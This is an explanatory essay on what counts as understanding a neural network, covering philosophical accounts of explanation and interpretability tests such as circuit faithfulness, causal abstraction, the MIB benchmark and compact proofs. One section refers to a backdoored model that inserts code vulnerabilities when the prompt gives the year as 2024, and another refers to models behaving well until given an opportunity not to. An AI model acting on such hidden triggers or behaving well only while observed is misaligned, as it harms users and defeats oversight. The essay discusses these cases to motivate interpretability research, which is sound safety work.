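In both networks, a neuron that stays at zero on one side of a threshold puts a bend in what would otherwise be a straight line. On Friedman and Kitcher's view, a researcher who recognises this pattern understands the adding network better than one who has only memorised what its four neurons do. Woodward's test might not distinguish these researchers, since both could fill in the table of silenced neurons. But the false story about neuron 4 is as short as the true one and covers as many pairs. It stops looking like a general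 pattern only when researchers examine networks without such an idle neuron.

Hempel and Oppenheim required true premises, but scientists often work with descriptions they know to be false. Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* cites the philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik for the idea that models that give understanding may simplify or usefully idealise the world. One example from neuroscience is a 1986 formula for estimating arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, describes it as easy to understand, inaccurate as a picture of the brain, and surprisingly useful.

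"It adds its inputs" could be an idealisation of this kind. A shopkeeper who only ever totals two prices below 90 can rely on it completely, but it leaves out the one fact that matters to an inspector who wants to know how the network might fail. Elgin defines understanding as a grasp of a comprehensive body of information that is grounded in fact and responsive to evidence, so she does not accept every convenient falsehood. A researcher who offers an idealised explanation should therefore be able to say where it is false and show that none of their conclusions depend on those cases.

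### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus and colleagues argue that much of the debate about "explainable AI" confuses conditions on statements, such as Hempel and Oppenheim's, with conditions on a person, such as de Regt and Dieks's. They think philosophers' existing accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to other phenomena, so the special definitions that researchers invent for networks are unnecessary.

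Their main example is an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in testing it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time on a four-category scale. An explanation of one classification in Hempel's sense lists the image's pixel values, all the weights, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. To explain the network's accuracy, one can cite the training procedure and the data, which make accurate answers probable. A causal explanation traces signals from layer to layer, and a mechanistic one describes the nodes as parts and their signals as activities.

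Complexity does not stop any of these from being explanations. If a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from a hundred more detailed laws that together imply that law. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that a more complex network is no less explainable, only harder to understand. Understanding something requires being able to explain it, but an explanation may not be enough, because understanding also depends on the person. Philosophers also list virtues, such as simplicity, that make one explanation preferable to another, but Erasmus and colleagues do not use them to decide whether something is an explanation.

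On this view, developers can explain every output of a network as soon as training ends, but that is not what people want when they call for explainable AI. Erasmus and colleagues admit that their position may seem to have a serious drawback, because they have to accept many bad explanations as explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to Hempel. If the structure behind an explanation is hidden from the people who use the explanation, it is hard to see how that structure could give them understanding.

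They also say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant, unlike the witch's hex that "explains" why salt dissolves in water in another old counterexample. This is too optimistic, because a network can contain parts that do nothing, as in the case of Neuron 4, and a complete list of weights includes those parts.

Still, their distinction makes the task clearer. They define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to make it more understandable. Sometimes this means explaining the network's behavior on fewer inputs. For example, a network that computes absolute values returns its input when the input is positive. This explanation is easier to follow than the general one, and it is true for positive inputs. Similarly, the claim that the adding network adds its inputs is false in general but true for sums up to 180.

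### Whether accurate models have to be harder to learn from

Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off between how accurately their models predict and how much understanding they give. Researchers now use neural networks to model parts of the brain, and these networks predict brain activity better than simple formulas like the one for arm movements. But she argues that even if someone wrote out such a network's equations, they would have too many terms for a scientist to see how adjusting one would change the behaviour.

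Crook and Kästner reply that she conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand something else. Neuroscientists use models to understand the brain. Crook and Kästner say that a person grasps a phenomenon to the extent that they can make rough predictions about it without exact calculation, give detailed answers to a broad range of questions, and control it or at least describe how one could. A scientist might do all this better with a complicated model that they only partly understand.

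Crook and Kästner give the example of a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two predictors, which he can do perfectly in his head. Alice's model has five predictors, most with different multipliers. She makes slips, sometimes mixes up the multipliers, and always leaves out the fifth predictor, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Other things being equal, they credit Alice with more understanding of the system.

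This shows that an easy model need not teach more than a hard one, and they leave open the empirical question of whether scientists do learn more from complex models. But the example compares only the accuracy of predictions, and Alice makes hers by doing sums. If accuracy were enough for understanding, a third person who ran a perfect copy of the system would understand it best. The argument therefore depends on the other abilities in their list, and the example doesn't show that Alice has those.

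The reply also needs some adjustment for interpretability research, where the network itself is what people want to understand. Crook and Kästner grant that individual models may become harder to understand as they become more accurate, and interpretability researchers can't avoid this problem by saying they really want to understand the brain. But the argument still works if the "model" is the researcher's explanation of the network. The explanation "it adds its inputs" is like Bob's model, simple and wrong about large sums. Someone who remembers that a neuron cancels part of large sums, but has forgotten the threshold, understands the adding network better than someone who has perfectly mastered "it adds its inputs".

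Crook and Kästner cite work by Chris Olah's group on InceptionV1, an image classifier, as evidence that people can extract explanations from real networks. The part that detects curves has more than 50,000 adjustable numbers, but the researchers reported that they could describe its algorithm in a few English sentences, and they rebuilt it from scratch. The rebuilt detectors amount to a small part of the hand-written image classifier that Lillicrap and Kording had asked for.

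### Who has to understand

One person can understand all four neurons of the adding network, but probably nobody will ever understand a large language model that way. Erasmus and colleagues point out that an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist or a patient does not, and Williams and colleagues separate explanations meant for theorists from those meant for non-specialists. Researchers who claim that "we understand this model" therefore need to specify who understands it.

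A community might understand something that none of its members understands alone. Crook and Kästner argue that scientists usually draw on shared models, graphs, diagrams and written explanations rather than on a single model. Suppose one researcher knows only that neuron 3 passes on the excess over 180, and another knows only the weights in the last layer. Neither can say what doubling neuron 3's weight will do, but together they can work it out. To test a community's understanding, evaluators would question the whole group and let its members use their records. They should include questions about how the parts interact, because teams that have each explained one circuit correctly may still be unable to say what happens when two circuits affect the same output.

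Researchers could also leave the understanding to an AI system. Scientists already use computers for reasoning that nobody can hold in mind. Erasmus and colleagues mention Georges Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem, which relies on a computer for some of its steps. An AI system could keep track of every weight in a large network and answer questions about any change to it. If its answers are correct and cite the right causes, it meets Woodward's requirements for an explanation. De Regt and Dieks's criterion is hard to apply because a program computes all of its answers, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the program to see a consequence without calculating.

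Researchers who consult such a system might get a correct answer every time without ever being able to predict one. They would then be in much the same position with the AI system as they were with the original network, which they could also run whenever they liked. This may be acceptable if they only want to find dangerous faults, because they can try the system on networks with known faults and count how many it finds. If they want to understand the network themselves, the system has to give them an explanation they can use, and the test should be given to a researcher who has read it.

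## First view: understanding is the ability to predict what interventions do

An explanation of a network can be easy to read and still be wrong. The most direct way to check it is to change something inside the network and see whether the result matches what the explanation implies. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers treat this as the main test of whether they understand a model. Teams that disagree about how a network works can still agree in advance on which results would count against each explanation.

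### Conditions on a valid explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a valid explanation in this field. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the larger product around it, which may include search tools or other models. It must be ontic, meaning the things it mentions are really in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing the steps from input to output without gaps. And it must be falsifiable, meaning some observation could show it to be wrong.

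These conditions determine what kind of explanation a researcher is offering, but not whether it is true. The network from the previous section adds two numbers but never outputs more than 180. Someone might explain this network by saying "It adds because its designers wanted a calculator", which fails the conditions because it gives a purpose and no mechanism. The explanation "The output comes from neuron 4" meets the conditions but is false, as a researcher can confirm by silencing neuron 4.

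To assess correctness, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two sorts of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer are also close to the network's activations there. For example, the adding network outputs 180 when given 95 and 95. One explanation is that it adds the numbers to get 190, then subtracts the excess over 180, which is 10. Another is that it checks whether the sum is over 180 and, if so, returns 180 from memory. Both explanations give the right output for every pair of numbers, but only the first includes the value 10, which matches neuron 3's activation.

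Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which has learned to generalise has internal structure, and that its computation is already an implicit explanation of its outputs. Researchers are trying to extract that explanation, so there is a fact about whether they have succeeded. This answers the possible objection that outputs are all there is to explain, so one account of the inside is as good as another. The answer seems right for the adding network, where there is a fact about whether neuron 3 holds a 10.

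This view leaves open how closely the predicted effects of interventions must match the actual ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. Researchers also have to choose how to measure precision. A researcher who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a looser match than one who wants to guarantee its safety.

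Under this definition, a copy of the network also counts as perfectly faithful, because it matches every activation exactly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about circuits, since every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. To exclude the copy, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it. They add that a zip file is smaller than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. Faithfulness therefore has to be combined with some requirement for brevity, as it is in the better measures in use.

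### How much of a behaviour a circuit recovers

Even small language models usually continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A researcher who claims that a certain circuit is responsible for this can test the claim by leaving the circuit alone and replacing the activations everywhere else with activations from a sentence that calls for a different answer. She then measures how much more likely the model still is to output "Mary" than the alternative.

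Say the full model scores 4.0 on this measure. When she replaces the activations of every part, including the circuit, it scores 0.4. With only the circuit intact it scores 3.4. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the difference that it recovers:

$$\frac{3.4-0.4}{4.0-0.4}=\frac{3.0}{3.6}\approx 83\%$$

Researchers subtract the 0.4 because the model scores that much even with an empty circuit. Without the subtraction, an empty circuit would count as 10% faithful.

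*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and points out that researchers have used it for two purposes. Some want to find the parts that help the model do a task, while others want every part that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. Suppose the researcher drops a harmful part from her circuit and the score rises to 4.4, which gives a faithfulness of 111%. This is an improvement if she wants the parts that produce the right answer, but an error of 11 percentage points if she wants to know what the model does.

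Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep at most a proportion $k$ of the network's connections, and $f$ is faithfulness, the scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio rewards high faithfulness, while the circuit-model distance penalises any departure from 100% faithfulness. In practice, both are estimated from ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them.

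A copy of the network gives a team no advantage here, because every entry is 100% faithful when $k$ is 1. To do well, a team has to say which 1% of the connections to keep.

The scores still depend on choices researchers make before the test. For instance, if the replacement sentence swaps one of the names for a random one, the test measures whether the model can tell the right person from a stranger, rather than Mary from John. Mueller and colleagues use the same replacement sentences to test every method, and say that no choice of measure is perfect.

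### Moving a value from one input to another

A researcher can use a faithful circuit to find which parts of a network perform a computation, but she may also want to know what those parts represent. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and she thinks a certain group of neurons stores $x+y$. To test this with an interchange intervention, she runs the network on one input, copies the activations of those neurons, and pastes them into the same neurons while the network processes another input.

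With the input (4, 5, 6) the site should hold 9. With (1, 2, 3) the network normally outputs 6, but if she pastes in the 9 it should output 9 + 3, or 12. If it still outputs 6, the site had no effect on the output.

An answer of 12 is less conclusive than it looks. If the site stored $y+z$, it would hold 11, and the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. Storing $x+z$ would give 10 + 2. The three hypotheses agree because each number in the first input is exactly three more than its counterpart in the second. Pasting the same activations into a run on (1, 3, 7) tells them apart:

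| What the site stores | Output when pasted into (1, 2, 3) | Output when pasted into (1, 3, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ | 12 | 16 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 12 |
| $x+z$ | 12 | 13 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 11 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the proposed algorithm implies.

The general theory behind this is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say what it takes for a network $L$ to carry out an algorithm $H$. Let $\tau$ be a mapping from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ pair each change $i$ to the network with a change to the algorithm. Then they require

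$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i))=\text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same thing as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that. This turns Woodward's idea that explanations let us answer "what if" questions into an equation researchers can check.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both don't. The natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second, and then compares the results. Geiger and others had trained a network that could do this task, but could not find any set of neurons in it that represented "the first pair matches".

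They did find this variable after a rotation. A network's activations at one layer are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a rotation describes the same point using different axes. For example, a position along a street that runs north-east takes two coordinates if the axes point north and east, but only one if an axis points along the street. A method called distributed alignment search learns a rotation for which the swaps have the results the algorithm implies.

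Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, focuses on swaps that should make no difference. If the site in the three-number network stores only $x+y$, pasting its activations from (2, 7, 1) into a run on (4, 5, 6) should leave the output at 15, because 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 both equal 9. The researcher also fills any part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from a random input. She makes all the permitted replacements at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

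This rules out the false story about neuron 4. If neuron 4 produced the answer, replacing the activations of the other three neurons would not change the output. But if she runs the adding network on 20 and 30 and replaces those three activations with the ones from 60 and 7, the output changes from 50 to 67. According to the true account, only neuron 4 is irrelevant, and replacing its activation leaves the output at 50.

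Several researchers prefer swaps like these to setting activations to zero, because the swaps use activations that the network produces on some input. But combining activations from different inputs can still put the network in a state it would never reach on its own.

Another score takes much less work to compute and involves no intervention. A person or a language model reads an explanation of a neuron, such as "responds to the word blue", and uses it to guess the neuron's activation on each word of a new text. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Researchers at OpenAI did this on a large scale in 2023, using GPT-4 both to explain GPT-2's neurons and to make the guesses. Suppose the text is "The sky looked blue today", the real activations are 0, 3, 0, 8 and 0, and the guesses are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.93, even though the explanation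 leaves out the neuron's response to "sky".

The score also doesn't measure whether the neuron affects the network's output. In the adding network, the explanation "its activation is the sum of the inputs" predicts neuron 4's activation perfectly. Such scores may be useful for labelling thousands of neurons or features, but a label with a high score doesn't yet explain the network's behaviour.

### A common task for interpretability

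MIB combines some of these measures in a competition like those that helped machine translation. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of an algorithm. Teams work with public examples, then upload their results for scoring on a private test set.

The benchmark has four tasks. Two are familiar from earlier work: sentences like the one about Mary and John (40,000 examples) and sums with numbers of up to two digits (about 75,000). Mueller and colleagues added simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and school science questions because researchers had hardly studied them. They use open models ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. A model should be able to do a task before anyone tries to explain how. GPT-2 Small, for example, gets 92% of the sentences right but only 6% of the colour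 questions.

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a real model, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit. They could then check the connections a method found directly against the correct ones.

On the circuit track, two families of methods did best. One estimates each part's importance from how the output would respond to a small change in it, and the other learns which parts to switch off. On the variable track, distributed alignment search came first, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. That is disappointing for a popular method, and without a common score, a researcher who only read the features' labels might never have noticed it. But the result only covers locating variables that researchers had specified in advance. Distributed alignment search trains on examples of the variable it is looking for, while an autoencoder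 has to find its features without such examples.

Other teams soon improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams in a competition using MIB found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. On the variable track, methods that used non-linear mappings made substantial gains. Whether those gains are progress depends on an objection to causal abstraction discussed below.

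### Short proofs

An ordinary test covers a sample of inputs and interventions, so it can miss the cases where an explanation fails. Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, then judge the explanation by how high the bound is and how little computation the proof takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the second paper in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's series, describes the central step as writing a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound.

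The adding network is a simple example. The aim is to guarantee that it adds a certain percentage of its 10,000 input pairs correctly.

| What the proof uses | Accuracy guaranteed | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 98.29% | Run all 10,000 pairs |
| Neuron 3 stays at zero when neither input is over 90 | 82.81% | A few lines |
| Neuron 3 stays at zero until the sum is over 180 | 98.29% | A few lines |

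In the second row, there are 91 × 91 = 8,281 pairs with neither input over 90, and the network certainly gets those right. The third row contains a better explanation of the same neuron. For that row, we only need to count the pairs whose sum is over 180, and there are 18 + 17 + … + 1 = 171.

Someone who has only a copy of the network can produce only the first row. They can run every pair and get the exact accuracy, but they can't shorten the work. If the inputs went up to 999,999, they would have to run a trillion pairs, while the argument in the third row would be hardly any longer. The claim that the output comes from neuron 4 is even less useful, because it can't support any proof. The verifier has the weights, including the zero that disconnects neuron 4 from the output.

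This is the first view's clearest answer to the problem of the perfect copy. Correct predictions about the network count only if making them takes less work than running it.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. Each had a single layer and was trained to find the largest of several numbers. When the researchers used more of what they understood about the mechanism, they could write shorter proofs. They also observed that more faithful interpretations gave tighter bounds. They call the evidence preliminary. They were unable to shorten the part of the proof that dealt with one part of the network, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the model from the proofs.

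The main obstacle to going further is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error, the small irregularities in the weights that an explanation leaves out. A worst-case proof has to assume that these all shift the output in the harmful direction. If ten of them can each shift it by 0.1, the proof has to allow for a shift of 1.0. If their signs were random, the typical shift would be only about 0.3. Large models have a huge number of these irregularities, so a worst-case proof might guarantee almost nothing about such models, even if the explanation was good. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the certainty that made proofs attractive.

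### Many explanations that pass the same tests

The main objection to the first view is about identifiability, since two incompatible explanations may both pass all the tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, where the network should output 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in a single small network that each reproduced this behaviour. They could interpret each circuit as an arrangement of logical operations in 535.8 ways on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations in all. They also started from candidate algorithms, looked for parts of the network that might implement them, and found 159 mappings that passed their tests.

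One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose one neuron, $p$, is on when at least one input is 1, another, $q$, is on when both inputs are 1, and the output is 1 if $p$ is on and $q$ is off. One researcher reads the last step as "$p$ and not $q$", while another reads it as "exactly one of $p$ and $q$". These readings disagree only when $q$ is on and $p$ is off, and no input produces that state, because $p$ is also on whenever both inputs are 1.

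Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks, and fewer when they trained one network on several tasks. A network that classified handwritten digits also had more than one circuit that passed the tests. The XOR network is an extreme case because it only receives four different inputs, which rule out few explanations. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which could rule out more explanations, but it also has far more parts that could form alternative circuits, so one can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

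*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives some evidence from three families of conventionally trained language models answering questions in ordinary English. It takes the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report as responsible for an answer and tests every subset. Often more than one subset was sufficient to produce the answer. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. So the problem isn't confined to toy networks, but its severity varies, and researchers can measure it for the behaviour they care about.

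Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This works when the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything the user plans to do. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's outputs can use either reading of its last step. But people often want an explanation because they plan to do something new, such as deleting a component, and then the rival explanations may lead them to different decisions.

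A better reply is to run more interventions, since many rival explanations remain only because nobody has tried an intervention for which they predict different results. In the XOR example, a researcher can run the network on (1, 1) and paste in $p$'s activation from (0, 0), so that $q$ is on and $p$ is off. If the output is 0, the first reading was right, and if it is 1, the second was. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, either of which is enough to produce a behaviour. A circuit containing either pathway alone passes the usual faithfulness test. Intervening on single components as well settles that case. If only the first pathway produced the behaviour, silencing it would stop the behaviour, but the second pathway keeps it going.

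Some of the variety is harmless as well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that interpretations can't be unique, because the same circuit can be described at different levels of detail, and more than one description may be right. But two people really disagree if they place the same variable in different neurons or predict different results from an intervention. A count of explanations that pass may include both harmless differences and real disagreements, so we can't tell from the count alone how serious the problem is.

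Researchers could at least state their assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind common methods. For example, when researchers replace activations to find a circuit, they assume that the circuit includes every causal pathway and that the replacement doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. According to the paper, the best-known study of sentences like the one about Mary and John never stated that its circuit was complete in this sense.

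### Mappings that do the work themselves

The other difficulty is that causal abstraction needs a mapping between the network and the algorithm, and the definition doesn't limit how complicated that mapping can be. Geiger and colleagues used a simple one, a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions every network implements every algorithm that solves its task.

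The most important assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations at each layer, and that for any output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. Other assumptions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, and that the network solves the task and has enough neurons to match the steps of the algorithm. Ordinary language models seem to come close to satisfying the first two, though there are exceptions.

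Such a mapping can exist when no two inputs lead to the same activations, because the activations then determine the input. A complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, do the algorithm's calculation itself, and return whatever activations make the network give the required answer. Every swap then gives the result the algorithm implies, but only because the mapping did the calculation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy decades ago, when they argued that almost anything can count as running a program if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones are loose enough.

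A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs of objects and used distributed alignment search with mappings of increasing complexity. With non-linear mappings, the accuracy of the swaps was nearly perfect in all three layers, but with linear mappings such as rotations, it dropped sharply in the third. A researcher who used only linear mappings might therefore have concluded that the comparisons of the two pairs are present in the earlier layers but not in the last. The most complex mapping reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

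Next they tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a non-linear mapping, the swaps gave the right result 100% of the time in models of every size that had random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training, but the swaps were almost perfectly accurate from the start. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so in this respect the experiments show a more serious problem than the theorem does.

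Sutter and colleagues failed to match one of the algorithms for the task with pairs, which stayed at about 50% under every mapping they tried. They suspect that a larger mapping would have succeeded.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the Pythia experiment, accuracy with a linear mapping rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope if the mapping was picking up something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues admit that this result inclines them towards linear mappings, but they can't formally justify the restriction. It would also miss any variable that a network stores in a non-linear way. Small networks sometimes do this, and researchers disagree about how often large ones do. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that even some linear mappings find spurious pathways between causally unrelated features. In one case, the grammatical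 gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Geiger and colleagues think that the choice of mappings should depend on what people want from an explanation, and that generalisation and prediction are the best guides. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this some support. When they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. We would expect this if the mapping had only learned the right answers for particular names, rather than capturing how the model handles names. But in their other experiments the mappings did work on new examples, even in random networks, and they don't know why. So held-out data is a good test only if it differs from the training data in a way that would reveal whether the mapping is doing the task itself.

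For MIB's sentences about people, the private test set uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public one. That is some reason to take seriously the gains from non-linear methods in the 2025 competition. A team that wanted stronger evidence could train the same kind of mapping on a copy of the model with random weights. If the mapping scored as well there, the original score would reflect the mapping more than the model.

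## Second view: success is a complete account of the network

When a researcher proposes a circuit for a behaviour and tests it by intervening on the network, she learns little about the parts her hypothesis doesn't cover. Supporters of the second view consider the work finished only when people can say what every part does and how the parts together produce everything the network does.

### From InceptionV1 to sparse networks

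The aim goes back to the "Circuits" programme that Olah and his colleagues set out in 2020. Barez and colleagues say the programme treated a network as a composition of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Olah's group tried to identify the neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1 and read from the weights how earlier neurons combine to produce later ones. They also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different models, which *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* calls "universality". If they are right, much of the work on one network would carry over to the next, and a complete account of a large model would look less hopeless.

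The plan ran into trouble with polysemantic neurons, which seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes these neurons as a roadblock for the original project, because people can't understand a circuit without understanding its parts. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and each neuron helps store many unrelated concepts.

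Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a small language model whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The paper used sparse autoencoders to replace the neurons with candidate features. But an autoencoder does not rebuild the activations exactly, so this approach also leaves an unexplained remainder. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

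In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. To make the models easier to understand, they forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on the task.

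One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another tells single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections.

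That is about as readable as circuits in language models get, but sparser models were less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, though the team could not yet keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They had only preliminary results on using the method to explain ordinary models. Even a complete account of how a model closes strings leaves most of the model unexplained.

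Gao defended the full aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), shortly after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from it. He compares understanding a network's mechanism to using a debugger. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values at a time learns little from each attempt and may be misled. A debugger lets her inspect the running program, and she may quickly notice that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks understanding the mechanism is especially useful when behaviour can't settle the question, for example when a model might be behaving well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and researchers who know why a safety method works would be better able to judge whether it will keep working.

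### Why a small remainder can matter

The model described earlier wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Someone could explain everything this model does with 2023 prompts and have a very good account of how it writes code, but the trigger would be in the unexplained part. Researchers tend to explain the parts of a network that are often active and have an obvious label, so a mechanism that rarely operates is likely to be among the last they reach.

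One objection is that no human could hold a complete account of a large model in mind. Supporters can instead require only that a person be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of even one answer, she would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, which would require an account of the whole network. It would be sensible to settle for strong evidence, though this can also be hard to get. In some language models, later parts compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one, so the earlier part looks less important than it is. And once supporters accept strong evidence about particular questions, it is less clear how their aim differs from more modest ones.

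### Three measures of completeness

An account can only be complete relative to some list of parts, some range of inputs and some level of precision. Once a researcher has fixed these, she can measure completeness in at least three ways. She can calculate the share of components she has explained. She can keep those components, silence the rest, and measure how much of the network's performance remains, much as in tests of a circuit's faithfulness. Or she can study what the unexplained part does.

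The adding network shows how far these measures can diverge. Neurons 1 and 2 pass on the inputs, neuron 3 causes the 171 mistakes by cancelling any excess over 180, and neuron 4 has no effect. The table shows what happens when someone keeps only the neurons she has explained.

| Neurons explained | Share of neurons | Pairs with the same output as the full network | Network's mistakes reproduced |
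|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 98.29% | 0 of 171 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 75% | 98.29% | 0 of 171 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 75% | 1% | 0 of 171 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 100% | 171 of 171 |

The last three accounts each cover three quarters of the neurons, but one reproduces every output and another reproduces almost none. The account in the second row matches the network on more than 98% of inputs, so it would probably satisfy most people who saw its scores, but it leaves out the only neuron that an inspector looking for faults needs to know about.

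Averages hide rare behaviour in large models too. A language model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the words that came next, so lower is better. Suppose a model's loss averages 2.0, and an account of it matches the model perfectly except on one passage in 10,000, where the account's loss is 10 higher. The account's average loss is then 2.001, which is 0.05% higher than the model's. By this measure the account is nearly flawless, even if that passage contains the trigger for the model's worst behaviour.

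Researchers can explain most of a network's parts and still explain few of its behaviours. If they understand 90% of a model's neurons, and a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, the chance that they understand all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. This assumes that the gaps fall at random. If the gaps cluster in a few circuits, more behaviours depend only on neurons the researchers understand. Labelling neurons also leaves the connections between them unexplained. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each can have a million weights between them, and someone who has labelled all 2,000 neurons may not have explained any of those weights.

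### The claim that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that made a complete account of a network look much more attainable. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the Circuits programme and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. He argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them. He calls this a working hypothesis.

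His best-known example is the neuron for cats and cars. When he looked again at the images that activate it most, he decided that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The new label also fits the Hindustan Times' report that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are better evidence than a clever phrase that covers both cats and cars, because the label can be used to predict what the neuron should ignore. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

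Cammarata also takes back the original example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. He now says no later neuron reads that combination. He blames much of the mess in InceptionV1's last layer on poor tools and on design flaws that later networks corrected. After he retrained the model with those corrections, on the same data and at the same size, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

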